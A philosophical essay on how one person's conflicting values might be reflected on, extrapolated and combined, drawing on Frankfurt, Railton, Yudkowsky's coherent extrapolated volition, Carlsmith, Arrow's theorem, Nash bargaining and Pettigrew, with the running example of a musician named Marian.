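David Velleman argued in 2002 that disowning one side of an inner conflict could do more harm than the conflict itself. He discussed the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt would presumably have advised him to side with the love and treat the hatred as alien. According to Velleman, the man was ill because he had already done this. He had disowned the hatred instead of living with it as part of a complicated relationship, and it came back as obsessions.

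The Rat Man's case alone can't show that siding with one desire usually harms people. Frankfurt could also reply that the Rat Man had repressed his hatred, whereas a wholehearted person knows what she feels and opposes it openly. Still, the case counts against equating mental health with freedom from inner conflict.

Patricia Marino (2011) questioned the comparison with contradiction, arguing that valuing two things that can't exist together is not in itself irrational or self-defeating. If someone holds two contradictory beliefs, at least one is false, but valuing two incompatible things doesn't imply that she is mistaken about either. She will be disappointed about one of them, as Marian is whenever she runs out of time, but people live with that kind of disappointment all their lives.

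Justin Coates (2017) went further and argued that an ambivalent person can act as well as anyone can. If two options are both of great value, a person who feels drawn to only one may have failed to appreciate the other. Marian could accept the orchestra post, follow through on it and still regret giving up her old life, and her regret would be a fair response to that loss.

These replies seem right about most conflicts, but Frankfurt's view still seems right about some. If the man with two attitudes to his friends is kind one week and domineering the next, he will probably lose the friends and satisfy neither value. He has a reason to change because these particular values defeat each other when he acts on both. If his own standards also condemn his wish to dominate, he knows to give up that wish.

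### Whether reflection would leave a single value

Some people think full reflection would remove inner conflict because it would leave a person with only one terminal value, something they care about for its own sake. In an online debate, a critic argued that evolution had left people with many values, because many things helped our ancestors to reproduce and they couldn't work out what those things were. A defender of the claim replied that these were drives, not all of which are values, and that people would endorse only one of them on reflection. The defender said that whenever two apparent values conflict, people should decide which matters more, until only one is left. The defender seems to have thought that this last value would be pleasure.

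A person can decide between conflicting values without giving any of them up, because a weighted combination of values can settle every choice that a single value can. The formula that divided Marian's month combined three values and determined how she should spend every hour. She could call the total "goodness" and say that she had only one value, but she would still care about all three. The critic pointed out that one can imagine trade-offs between the happiness of bald people and the happiness of people with hair, but nobody concludes from this that they must stop caring about one group.

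The critic had once used a similar method of reflection but had given it up. The critic compared two thought experiments until one of the feelings they produced weakened, then adopted the principle behind the stronger feeling. The critic thought this favoured simple principles because they were easier to think of, and that irrelevant associations affected the outcome. For example, endless passive happiness sounds good if one pictures a Buddhist on a lotus and bad if one pictures a heroin addict. The outcome also depended on which values were compared, since artistic expression seems less important next to saving lives and more important next to not giving offence.

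The defender replied that these were reasons to reflect carefully, and that better information would correct some of the errors. But the order in which cases are considered affects even professional philosophers' judgments, so careful reflection may not be enough.

Another participant asked whether someone who cared only about pleasure would murder their own child in return for a greater pleasure. The defender answered that most people wouldn't believe any pleasure could make up for the loss. He added that people don't always choose what they would enjoy, and that to enjoy one's children one has to value them in a way that rules out accepting such offers. He concedes a good deal with this last point, because if a parent has to value the child for its own sake to get the pleasure, then pleasure isn't the only thing the parent values. Even someone who did care only about pleasure would have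 to weigh the pleasure of music against the pleasure of company, and so would still have a version of Marian's original conflict.

### Refining one's values before choosing

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a different reason to reflect. They prove that under certain conditions a person can expect to do better if she refines her values before she chooses. This extends an earlier result that free information about the world can't be expected to make a rational person's choices worse.

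In their model, refining means dividing a broadly described action into more specific ones. Suppose Marian assigns a value of 6 to spending Saturday at the food bank, more than to anything else she could do that day. She has never asked whether she would rather sort tins or cook. She thinks there is a 50% chance that on reflection she would value both tasks at 6, and a 50% chance that she would value one at 8 and the other at 4, but she doesn't know which. If she doesn't reflect, she is equally likely to end up with either task, so the day is worth 6 on average. If she reflects and picks the better task, the day is worth 6 half the time and 8 the other half, or 7 on average.

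The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average of them. If u₁ and u₂ are the values she would give the two tasks and q is the probability of the first, then max(u₁, u₂) is greater than qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂ unless u₁ and u₂ are equal. The two main assumptions London and Mohseni need are that she thinks the tasks might differ in value, and that the value she now gives the broad action equals the value she expects to give it after reflection. They call the second assumption the refinement reflection principle.

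The basic theorem assumes that reflection takes no time or effort. If each round takes a fixed amount of time and effort and brings less than the one before, she should continue only while the next round's expected gain is at least the value of that time and effort. For example, if successive rounds would gain her 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the time and effort for each are worth 0.3, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 0.9.

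Refinement may also remove a conflict without any weighing of one value against another. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Similarly, if Marian looks more closely at the orchestra post, she may discover a version of it, perhaps with fewer tours and a house near her sister, that is better than her present life for both music and family. She could then accept it without deciding which matters more. The theorem shows only that this has some probability above zero, which may be tiny, and only if she already thinks such a version possible.

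The main result fails if Marian can't choose between the specific actions. If the organiser assigns the tasks, knowing that she prefers cooking won't improve her Saturday. The result also depends on her trusting her own reflection. In Armstrong's example, the first philosopher a man meets will convince him for good, so he has no reason to make his present valuation match what he expects to think later.

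The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person states more precisely the commitments she already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform what she cares about. Their result therefore gives Marian a reason to think harder about her options, but no reason to drop a value because it conflicts with another. If she expects reflection to make her care less about music, she can't use the theorem to decide whether to reflect, because it would measure the gain by values she doesn't yet hold.

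## Which self, and which procedure, defines what a person would want

Many philosophers have defined a person's good as what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. If they are right, Marian's present opinion of the orchestra post matters less than the opinion of a better-informed Marian. But her values conflict, and better-informed versions of her could settle the conflict differently. Anyone who defends the definition has to say which version counts and how she should reflect.

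### From informed desire to advice

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever a person desires is good for her. But people often desire things by mistake. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that a thirsty man stops wanting the glass in front of him once he learns that it contains poison. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered fixing this problem by defining a person's future good as what she would desire now if she correctly foresaw the results of every action open to her. Rawls added in 1971 that she should know what it would be like to carry out each plan. In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi added that she should be in the state of mind that most favours rational choice.

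In 1979, Richard Brandt described a process for getting from a person's actual desires to her informed ones, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that she repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that would change her desires. Nobody tells her what to value, and Brandt defines as good whatever she would still desire at the end. A smoker might picture a diseased lung each time he reached for a cigarette, and if his craving faded, Brandt would call the craving irrational.

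Brandt's procedure for working out what a person would want allows only logic, the science of the person's day and other public evidence. In *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, the online writer Gwern mentions Loeb's objection that a person's good would then depend on the state of science. For example, before doctors linked smoking with cancer, smoking a pipe might have counted as good for a man it was killing. Other theorists asked what people would want with full information.

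However, a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

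Peter Railton avoided this difficulty in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want for the actual one. He defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he thought about his actual position "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and were "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". The informed film-goer has no use for a timetable, but she would want her actual self to consult one. In Railton's own example, which Zhuang (2025) retells in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but only clear liquids would help him. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called the informed self an Ideal Advisor, and philosophers now call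 accounts of this kind ideal adviser theories.

Railton didn't say how the informed self should decide what to recommend to the actual self. Shemmer points out that a man's informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would take this as a sign of spite, not as evidence that hard work is good for the man. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone, and Railton set out to define what is good for someone. Shemmer suggests instead that the informed self must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has reason to trust. If the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, he may want his actual self to convert too, but he can't show his actual self why he should. Shemmer would disregard such advice,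 although he thinks the resulting theory no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) debates a broader theory, Lewis's proposal that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. Suppose Marian has no desire to garden but, after picturing a gardener's life in detail, wishes she did. On Lewis's account, gardening is a value for her. If in the same way she wanted her music to rule her life, and also wanted her family to rule it, both would be values for her, and the definition wouldn't rank them.

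### The diamond in the second box

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to say what a very powerful AI should do for humanity without writing down a list of moral principles for it. He proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Most of the proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but it starts with extrapolating the wishes of one person.

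Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, because he wanted it only for the diamond he thought was inside.

In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he made up that reason and is really acting out of hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred whose hatred had faded would look back on the decision with horror. Unlike the correction in the boxes case, this one doesn't require Fred to be wrong about any fact outside his own mind. Yudkowsky resolves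 a conflict between Fred's attitudes in favor of the one Fred hopes will prevail.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is high when the result is random or too hard to predict, as when a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person wouldn't want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't.
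- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

Better prediction can reduce some kinds of spread, but it can't remove muddle. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. She can foresee both results perfectly and still not know what to do, because either choice would make her prefer the other. Marian would be muddled about the orchestra post in the same way if she longed for home whenever she was on tour and for the orchestra whenever she was at home.

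Yudkowsky thought that distant selves should be better at stopping things than at starting them. Suppose people's remote future selves have an 80 per cent chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. In his view, this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes there are. (He soon decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, in case they made later improvements too difficult.)

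### Two evenings of reflection

A conflict between values can cause both muddle and spread. Suppose Marian is working out how many hours a month she should give the food bank, and she has two arguments to consider. One is that a hungry stranger's need counts as much as a friend's, which would lead her to give 50 hours. The other is that a person's first duty is to those who depend on her, which would lead her to give 10. She accepts an argument if it would change her view by 25 hours or less, and otherwise dismisses it as fanatical or callous.

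On a calm evening she starts by thinking that the food bank deserves 25 hours. On another evening she is tired and resentful because two volunteers have let her down, and she starts at 15 hours. The table shows what happens on each evening if she considers the arguments in either order.

| Mood | Starting view | Argument she hears first | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
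| Calm | 25 | Strangers | 50 | 50 |
| Calm | 25 | Family | 10 | 10 |
| Tired | 15 | Strangers | 15 | 10 |
| Tired | 15 | Family | 10 | 10 |

If Marian reflects when she is calm and hears the argument about strangers first, she raises the hours she gives the food bank from 25 to 50. The argument about family would then take 40 hours away from the food bank, so she dismisses it. If she reflects when she is tired and hears the argument about family first, she lowers her hours from 15 to 10 and then dismisses the argument about strangers. Going over the arguments again would change nothing in either case. The two Marians know the same facts and have considered the same arguments, yet one gives the food bank five times as many hours as the other.

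Fred, by contrast, can learn about the boxes in any order and will still ask for box B, because he judges every new fact by the same wish for a diamond. Marian's arguments each appeal to something she already values, and accepting one changes the standard by which she judges the other. If she cared only about feeding as many people as possible, the argument about family could change her mind only by giving her new facts, such as that exhausted volunteers serve fewer meals. She would then reach the same answer whichever argument she heard first.

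A defender of extrapolation might say that a tired and resentful person isn't reflecting under good conditions, and Harsanyi's requirement would exclude her preferences in that state. Smith cites Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness or despair can weaken a person's desire for something without making her think it any less good. If that lowered Marian's starting view, we should ignore that view. But resentment may also have made her notice that she does more than her share, which she is too polite to admit when she is calm. Even if we ignore the tired evening, the two calm reflections still end at 50 hours and 10.

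She could instead consider both arguments together and split the difference. If she started out calm, she would then settle at 30 hours, which is a third answer, and she would have to decide that the arguments deserved equal weight. A real person meets far more than two arguments, and even ten can come in 3,628,800 different orders. Nobody knows whether most of these orders would lead to the same answer.

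Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might reach different results, each acceptable by its own standards, if it started from different definitions of what people want. He didn't mind as long as people would be happy with the result. He later said, in a remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on his proposal, that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. Where reflection could settle in several places, it should keep acceptable options open instead of deciding for the person. Marian gives the food bank at least 10 hours in every row of the table, so an AI could help her protect those 10 hours and let her decide about the next 40. This is cautious, but she still has to make the decision she found difficult. The coherent part can also shrink as we include more moods and orders. If she would end at zero on one dreadful evening, including that evening would remove even the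 10 hours from the coherent part.

### Too many advisers

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes during her life, so she has a different informed self for each period. An informed version of Marian as she was before her daughter's birth would probably advise her to join the orchestra, while an informed version of her present self might advise her to stay.

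Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider three replies to this objection and find problems with each. We could listen to only one adviser, such as the one for Marian's fortieth birthday, but the choice would be arbitrary. We could combine their advice, but we would need to know how to trade one adviser's preferences against another's. Or we could assume that all her advisers would agree, but this is a substantial claim that would need defending.

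Sobel doubted that a single adviser could live every life open to Marian and then compare them. He thought that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. A woman who has toured the world's concert halls, for example, can't easily find out how content she would have been in a village choir. The adviser would therefore have to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel thought that remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that so many memories might drive the adviser mad. He also feared that an adviser who had known a perfect existence would think her ordinary counterpart better off dead, much as a person might think the same of herself if she had severe brain damage.

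Gwern replies that these last worries treat the adviser as an ordinary human. He also rejects the assumption that she must never make a mistake. Stephen Campbell argued in a master's thesis that she could compare lives two at a time and rank them accurately without perfect precision, as people do with flavours of ice cream. These are good replies to the worries about memory and madness, but they do less to answer the objection that Marian has too many advisers, because better memory wouldn't make her two informed selves agree if they care about different things.

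One of Gwern's readers suggested that if a person's informed selves disagree about two lives, neither life may be better for her. This may well be true, but then Marian has no better option to discover in the choices where she most wanted advice.

### Whether she has reason to listen

Rosati objected that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that she may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gave the example of a woman who bluntly tells her friends their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser would have to sympathise with them. But if the woman doesn't sympathise with them, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it give her no reason to order it.

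In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied that a person's motives include her ideals for herself. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser's sympathy isn't foreign to her. This reply works best for people whose ideals agree. Marian wants to be both a devoted mother and a serious musician, and each ideal would lead her to trust a different adviser.

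Zhuang raises a similar doubt about a man who has no feeling for music, although an informed version of him would love it. Zhuang thinks it odd to say that a music festival would be good for this man. This seems too strict, since people often benefit from things they have yet to learn to love. But the festival would benefit him only if he did learn to love music, and would otherwise just bore him.

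Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives, such as a life of close attention to other people and a life of deliberate insensitivity. To appreciate either life, one has to be a certain sort of person, and someone who could become both sorts at will might have no settled character from which to prefer one life to the other. Norlin answered that Rosati hadn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that a theorist could use a weaker standard, defining a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

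David Enoch asked in 2005 why someone who thinks people's attitudes determine what is good for them should want to improve those attitudes first. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a faulty watch may be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and we would not have that reason to charge it. Similarly, if Marian's attitudes determine what is good for her, it is unclear how her uninformed attitudes could be mistaken.

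Enoch's question is easy to answer in Fred's case. Fred already wants a diamond, and asking for box A is a mistake by the standard of that wish. But this doesn't explain why anyone should replace a wish that isn't a means to something else.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 offer a reply that would weaken several of these objections. Railton and others wanted to define what is good for a person, so they need a clear and plausible answer in every case. Muehlhauser and crazy88 read Yudkowsky as wanting only a method for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what a person values. Such a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

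This reply also seems to answer Enoch, because a method for finding something out aims at a fact that doesn't depend on the method. But then we need to know what that fact is. Reflection may reveal the rate at which Marian values the food bank if she already values it at some definite rate, but if her present values allow anything from 10 hours to 50, there is no more precise answer to find.

In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky wrote that the easier part of the task would be for an AI to separate what a person ultimately values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and work out what she would then decide. If she were about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, the AI would give her water. He added that extracting one coherent set of goals from a messy human mind would take more than this.

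### Choosing a procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that extrapolation owes much of its appeal to cases like the bleach. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If he learned the truth, he would stop worrying about the robot but still care about puppies as much as before.

Carlsmith contrasts this with the case of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these three opinions, but the conflict doesn't come from a factual mistake, so he can't determine which one by correcting his factual beliefs.

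If reflection is supposed to turn such conflicts into a coherent set of values, we need a way to distinguish good reflection from brainwashing. Suppose Marian learns that a novel turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. She would call this corruption now, but insight after reading the novel. Carlsmith considers whether the standard for good reflection could come from outside her attitudes, from her actual attitudes, or from her idealised ones.

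Full information is the most promising standard that doesn't depend on Marian's own attitudes. If she knew everything, she would have no reason to delay a decision in case she learned something new. But facts alone don't tell her what to want for its own sake, so her values might conflict just as much. The result might also depend on the order in which she learned things. And she might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold all that information. With such a brain, she might recommend a world that the present Marian couldn't understand and that contained nothing she now loves. It is hard to see why the present Marian should trust that recommendation merely because it came from someone who used to be her.

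We could also specify how Marian should reflect, for example by requiring her to be calm and sympathetic, or to prefer simple principles to strong intuitions. Simplicity has a good record in science, where independent facts show which methods work. But Carlsmith's opponents believe there are no such facts about what is ultimately worth wanting, so they are making their own value judgement when they choose between a calm Marian and a passionate one.

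### Letting her meta-preferences choose

It seems fairer to let Marian choose the procedure herself. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this idea, since an AI would first determine which of Fred's desires he wants it to take into account, and only then what his volition favours. Marian's meta-preferences would likewise determine which of her conclusions count. For example, she may want to disregard any conclusion she reaches when tired, which would eliminate half of the table.

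The calm reflections would still end at 50 hours and 10 hours. If Marian also thinks that one should listen first to people who have nobody to speak for them, she should hear the argument about strangers first, and she ends at 50. But if she thinks just as firmly that one should listen first to people one has made promises to, she should hear the argument about family first, and she ends at 10. Her meta-preferences conflict because they come from the same two loyalties as her values.

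She could look for a further preference about which meta-preference to follow, but few people seem to have settled preferences at that level. Carlsmith suggests that someone asked to set up a procedure for working out their own values might answer differently depending on the weather or what they had eaten for breakfast. The same things might influence which of these answers they thought best represented them.

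It is also unclear why meta-preferences should always take priority over the preferences they are about. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, perhaps because it is kinder. But suppose a man was taught that homosexuality is a sin, and he loves another man but wishes he didn't. Many people would hope he loses the wish and keeps the love. So the fact that Harriet's wish is a desire about a desire isn't enough to justify siding with it.

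If Marian's present meta-preferences determine the procedure, nothing can show that she was wrong to hold them. Yet people change their minds about methods when they see the results. If Marian learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her indifferent to her daughter, she would distrust the method.

Appealing to the meta-preferences that Marian would have after reflecting well is circular, because we wanted to know what reflecting well consists of. Requiring only that she would choose the procedure again after going through it is too easy to satisfy. The Marian who ends at 50 hours may be glad that she heard about strangers first, and the one who ends at 10 may be glad that she didn't. Even a cult's recruitment could meet this requirement, since a convert may be glad that he went through it.

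We could instead require more checking, such as having ten copies of Marian think about each step for a thousand years before she takes it. But one can always ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, and who would check their work. In practice, people stop checking when it is no longer worth the effort. Carlsmith argues that someone who wants an ideal procedure to define what is good for Marian can't stop for that reason, because any stopping point might leave a mistake that more checking would have removed.

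### Drifting by steps that each self endorses

Stuart Armstrong described how he might approve of every step in a series of changes to his values and still end up with values he now finds appalling. He starts by wanting to be more altruistic. The next Armstrong cares equally about all humans and begins to care more about animals. The next sees no reason to favour humans, so he cares equally about everything that can feel. The one after that thinks the boundary between what can and can't feel is unclear, so he extends his concern to all living things. But viruses make the boundary of life unclear too, so the next Armstrong cares about everything worthwhile, including art. His successor decides that anything can be beautiful and cares about everything that exists. The last Armstrong is distressed to see living things destroying one another and destroying valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe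 out all life and preserve whatever is left.

Each version of Armstrong wants to become the next one, but the first doesn't want to become the last. If we check only whether he approves of the next step, we will let him go all the way. Armstrong would rather let his starting values prevail whenever the conflict is large. He denies that the final values deserve special credit because they grew out of his own, since torture could also give him new values. If someone told him that his own wishes led there, he would take it as a warning and choose a different path.

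Several of the steps also rely on the mistaken inference that two things don't differ because the boundary between them is unclear. The same reasoning would imply that nobody is bald, since there is no exact point at which thinning hair becomes baldness. A more careful Armstrong might have stopped early. But the general problem remains, because a person could drift just as far through a series of changes in what he wanted to be like, without making a logical mistake.

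Giving the starting values a veto could also block improvements. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. With a veto over the future, they might have prevented changes that most of their descendants consider obviously good. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people alive today. Their horror is therefore a reason to re-examine the steps, but it doesn't prove that the steps were wrong.

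### What the possible selves agree on

Carlsmith considers the hope that nearly all sensible procedures would lead a person to the same values. In that case, Marian's mood, the order of the arguments and her choice of meta-preferences wouldn't matter. Even if different procedures led to different values, her possible selves might still agree about a lot. Hardly any of them would want her to spend her life torturing cats, so she can be confident that doing so would be a mistake by her own standards.

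Some people argue that it is rational to bet that the procedures agree. If they do, a person who ignores them misses something, and if they don't, she loses nothing by following one. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this is true only of people who have no firm values yet. Marian is certain that she shouldn't abandon her daughter. If one procedure led her to do so when others would not have, she would have given up something precious for an arbitrary result. The reader proposed cautious procedures that leave a person's firm convictions alone and help her with matters she is undecided about. Marian could keep her commitment to her daughter fixed and reflect on the hours between 10 and 50.

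Carlsmith concludes that a person's possible selves can advise her but have no authority over her unless she gives it to them. One of his friends was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject both that self and the procedure that had produced it. Marian, likewise, can learn from the self who gives 50 hours and the one who gives 10, but if nothing in her present values favours either, she has to decide what to care about more. Until she does, an outsider can at best predict what she would choose on a particular evening.

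## Ways to combine one person's conflicting values

Suppose Marian finishes reflecting and her values still conflict. Defining her extrapolated preferences then requires a rule for combining several judgments into one. Economists have devised many such rules for groups of people, and some philosophers have applied them to the parts of a single person. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same values.

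### Letting each value vote

Marian has a free week and could take a music course, stay with her sister or run a food drive. Suppose her values rank these plans as follows:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Course | Sister | Food drive |
| Family | Sister | Food drive | Course |
| Charity | Food drive | Course | Sister |

If each value gets one vote, the course beats the visit by two votes to one, the visit beats the food drive, and the food drive beats the course. Her combined preferences are circular, although each value gives a coherent ranking. If she compares any two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Giving points for each place produces a three-way tie, because every plan comes first, second and third once.

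May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which some people seemed to choose this way. He described three imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z, to 62 college students. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. The students had to choose between two partners at a time. Seventeen students (27 per cent) chose x over y, y over z and z over x, each time taking the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. If all 62 had chosen at random, we would expect about eight to make these three choices.

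The students knew how the partners ranked on each criterion but not how large the gaps were. Someone who doesn't know how much richer z is than x has little to go on except the number of criteria on which each is better, and might choose differently between real people. Even so, most of the students didn't choose in a circle.

The economist Andreas Papandreou reported an experiment on whether preferences are transitive in December 1952, at the same meeting where May presented his results. He had asked 18 students to choose between bundles of four tickets, such as three for basketball and one for a symphony concert. In at least 704 of 810 cases, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that their preferences were transitive. This doesn't contradict May's results, because each case involved only two kinds of entertainment. Two criteria either agree or tie, so they can't produce a majority cycle.

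### How far Arrow's theorem applies within one person

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting isn't the only voting rule with a serious flaw. His theorem covers every rule that takes several rankings of three or more options and produces one combined ranking without cycles. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every ranking puts one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
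- The combined order of two options depends only on how each ranking orders those two.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

Arrow wrote his conditions with citizens in mind, and some of them matter less within one person. Marian wouldn't wrong her music by always putting her daughter first, as a dictator wrongs the people he ignores. Her values may also never produce the troublesome combinations of rankings. For example, she might be deciding only how many hours to give the food bank, with each value best served by some number and less well served the further she moves from it. If those numbers are 10, 20 and 50, then 20 beats every other number in a majority vote among the three values.

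The theorem also assumes that we know nothing about the values except how they rank the options. But Marian may know that a plan would harm her music far more than it would help her family. If she can compare gains and losses like this, she can add them up, and the theorem doesn't apply. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) make a similar distinction in *Moral Uncertainty*. They use voting as a model for combining moral theories that only rank options, and separately discuss theories that also measure how far apart the options are.

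### Adding scores and bargaining

Suppose Marian can join a touring orchestra (plan A), take a part-time post nearer home (plan B) or give up performing (plan C). The plans score 10, 6 and 1 for music and 2, 5 and 8 for family. If she adds the scores, A wins with 12.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for two people who are bargaining. The rule multiplies how much each person would gain from an agreement, compared with having no agreement, and picks the agreement with the largest product. If Marian's two values are treated as the bargainers and both would score 0 without an agreement, B wins with 30. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

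| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 9 | A |
| Sum, with family scores doubled | 14 | 16 | 17 | C |
| Product | 20 | 30 | 8 | B |
| Product, with family scores doubled | 40 | 60 | 16 | B |
| Product, if music is sure of 5 without agreement | 10 | 5 | ruled out | A |

If the family scores show only how the plans compare for her family, doubling them doesn't change their meaning. But it can change which plan has the highest sum, so adding the scores requires assuming how much family life a point of music is worth. If we multiply the family scores by a number t, A has the highest sum when t is below 4/3, C when t is above 5/3, and the compromise only in between. Comparing products doesn't require a common unit, because doubling one set of scores doubles every product and leaves the plans in the same order.

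The product instead requires a no-agreement point. If music would score 5 without an agreement, plan B improves on that by only 1, while plan A improves on it by 5. When two people fail to agree, they can part, and we can often tell what they would do next, but Marian's values can't separate in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider several substitutes, including the worst score available for each side, the average result of a lottery between the sides' favourite plans, and the result of doing nothing.

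With the worst available scores, 1 for music and 2 for family, the product still picks B. Now suppose someone mentions plan D, which scores 1 for music and −10 for family. Marian would never choose D, but it lowers the worst family score to −10. The products become 108 for A and 75 for B, so A wins. The product is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it breaks the third condition by letting D change the order of A and B.

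Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They raise each theory's gain to the power of that theory's probability, so that likelier theories count for more. Marian's weights would instead have to show how much music and family each matter to her, because she isn't unsure which of them is the true value. Setting those weights requires part of the comparison that the product was supposed to avoid. But the weights can be much less precise with the product than with a weighted sum. With no-agreement scores of 0, the product picks B whenever music has between 21 and 64 per cent of the weight, while a weighted sum on the original scales picks B only between about 38 and 43 per cent.

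We can also apply the product to the lotteries Soares suggested, which would get Marian out of the theatre job. With equal weights, the result is a fair coin flip between the orchestra and the school. If music has two-thirds of the weight, the orchestra's chance is five in eight.

Some philosophers prefer to keep the sum but first rescale each set of scores so that all have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. This multiplies Marian's family scores by about 1.5, and B wins with 13.5, against 13.0 for each of the other plans. But adding plan D would change this result to A as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of the sum to bargaining, but they didn't think the question was settled.

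### Averaging past, present and future selves

Sobel objected that a person has a different informed self for each period of her life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew accepts that people's values change and proposes averaging them. He had spent more than ten years deciding whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change what he cared about.

Pettigrew proposes that a person should consider each way her life might go and ask how much utility each of the selves she would have in that life would assign to it. She takes a weighted average of these utilities, then chooses the option with the highest expected average according to her present beliefs. Pettigrew prefers averaging utilities to combining rankings, which would run into Arrow's theorem. He also argues that if the combined utilities aren't a weighted average, they could be changed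 to be closer to every self's utilities.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Conservation suits her present values better, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then like the job. Suppose she rates conservation at 6 now and would still rate it at 6 later. She rates police work at 3 now but would come to rate it at 7. If her present and future selves count equally, conservation averages 6 and police work 5, so she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight.

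To calculate such averages, she needs to put the selves' scores on one scale. She could give 1 to each self's best possible life and 0 to its worst, but then a self who cared passionately about everything would count the same as one who hardly cared about anything. Pettigrew also discusses looking for matching intervals, which are differences that matter equally to two selves. If Marian at 20 and at 40 would mind a week of toothache equally, that could supply a common unit. This should work well for selves who share most of their values, but is harder to apply after a complete change of outlook.

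Pettigrew treats the weights given to past and future selves as a separate problem. Past selves may deserve some weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices, as Marian does from the hours she spent practising scales as a girl. Derek Parfit suggested that people may care less about future selves with whom they have less in common. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has objected that discounting future selves in this way can leave a person open to exploitation. For example, Fernando would like to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that after he retires he will want his children to have it. If his present self always has the most weight, he might pay to sign the commitment now and pay again to escape it later. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't show that someone is irrational.

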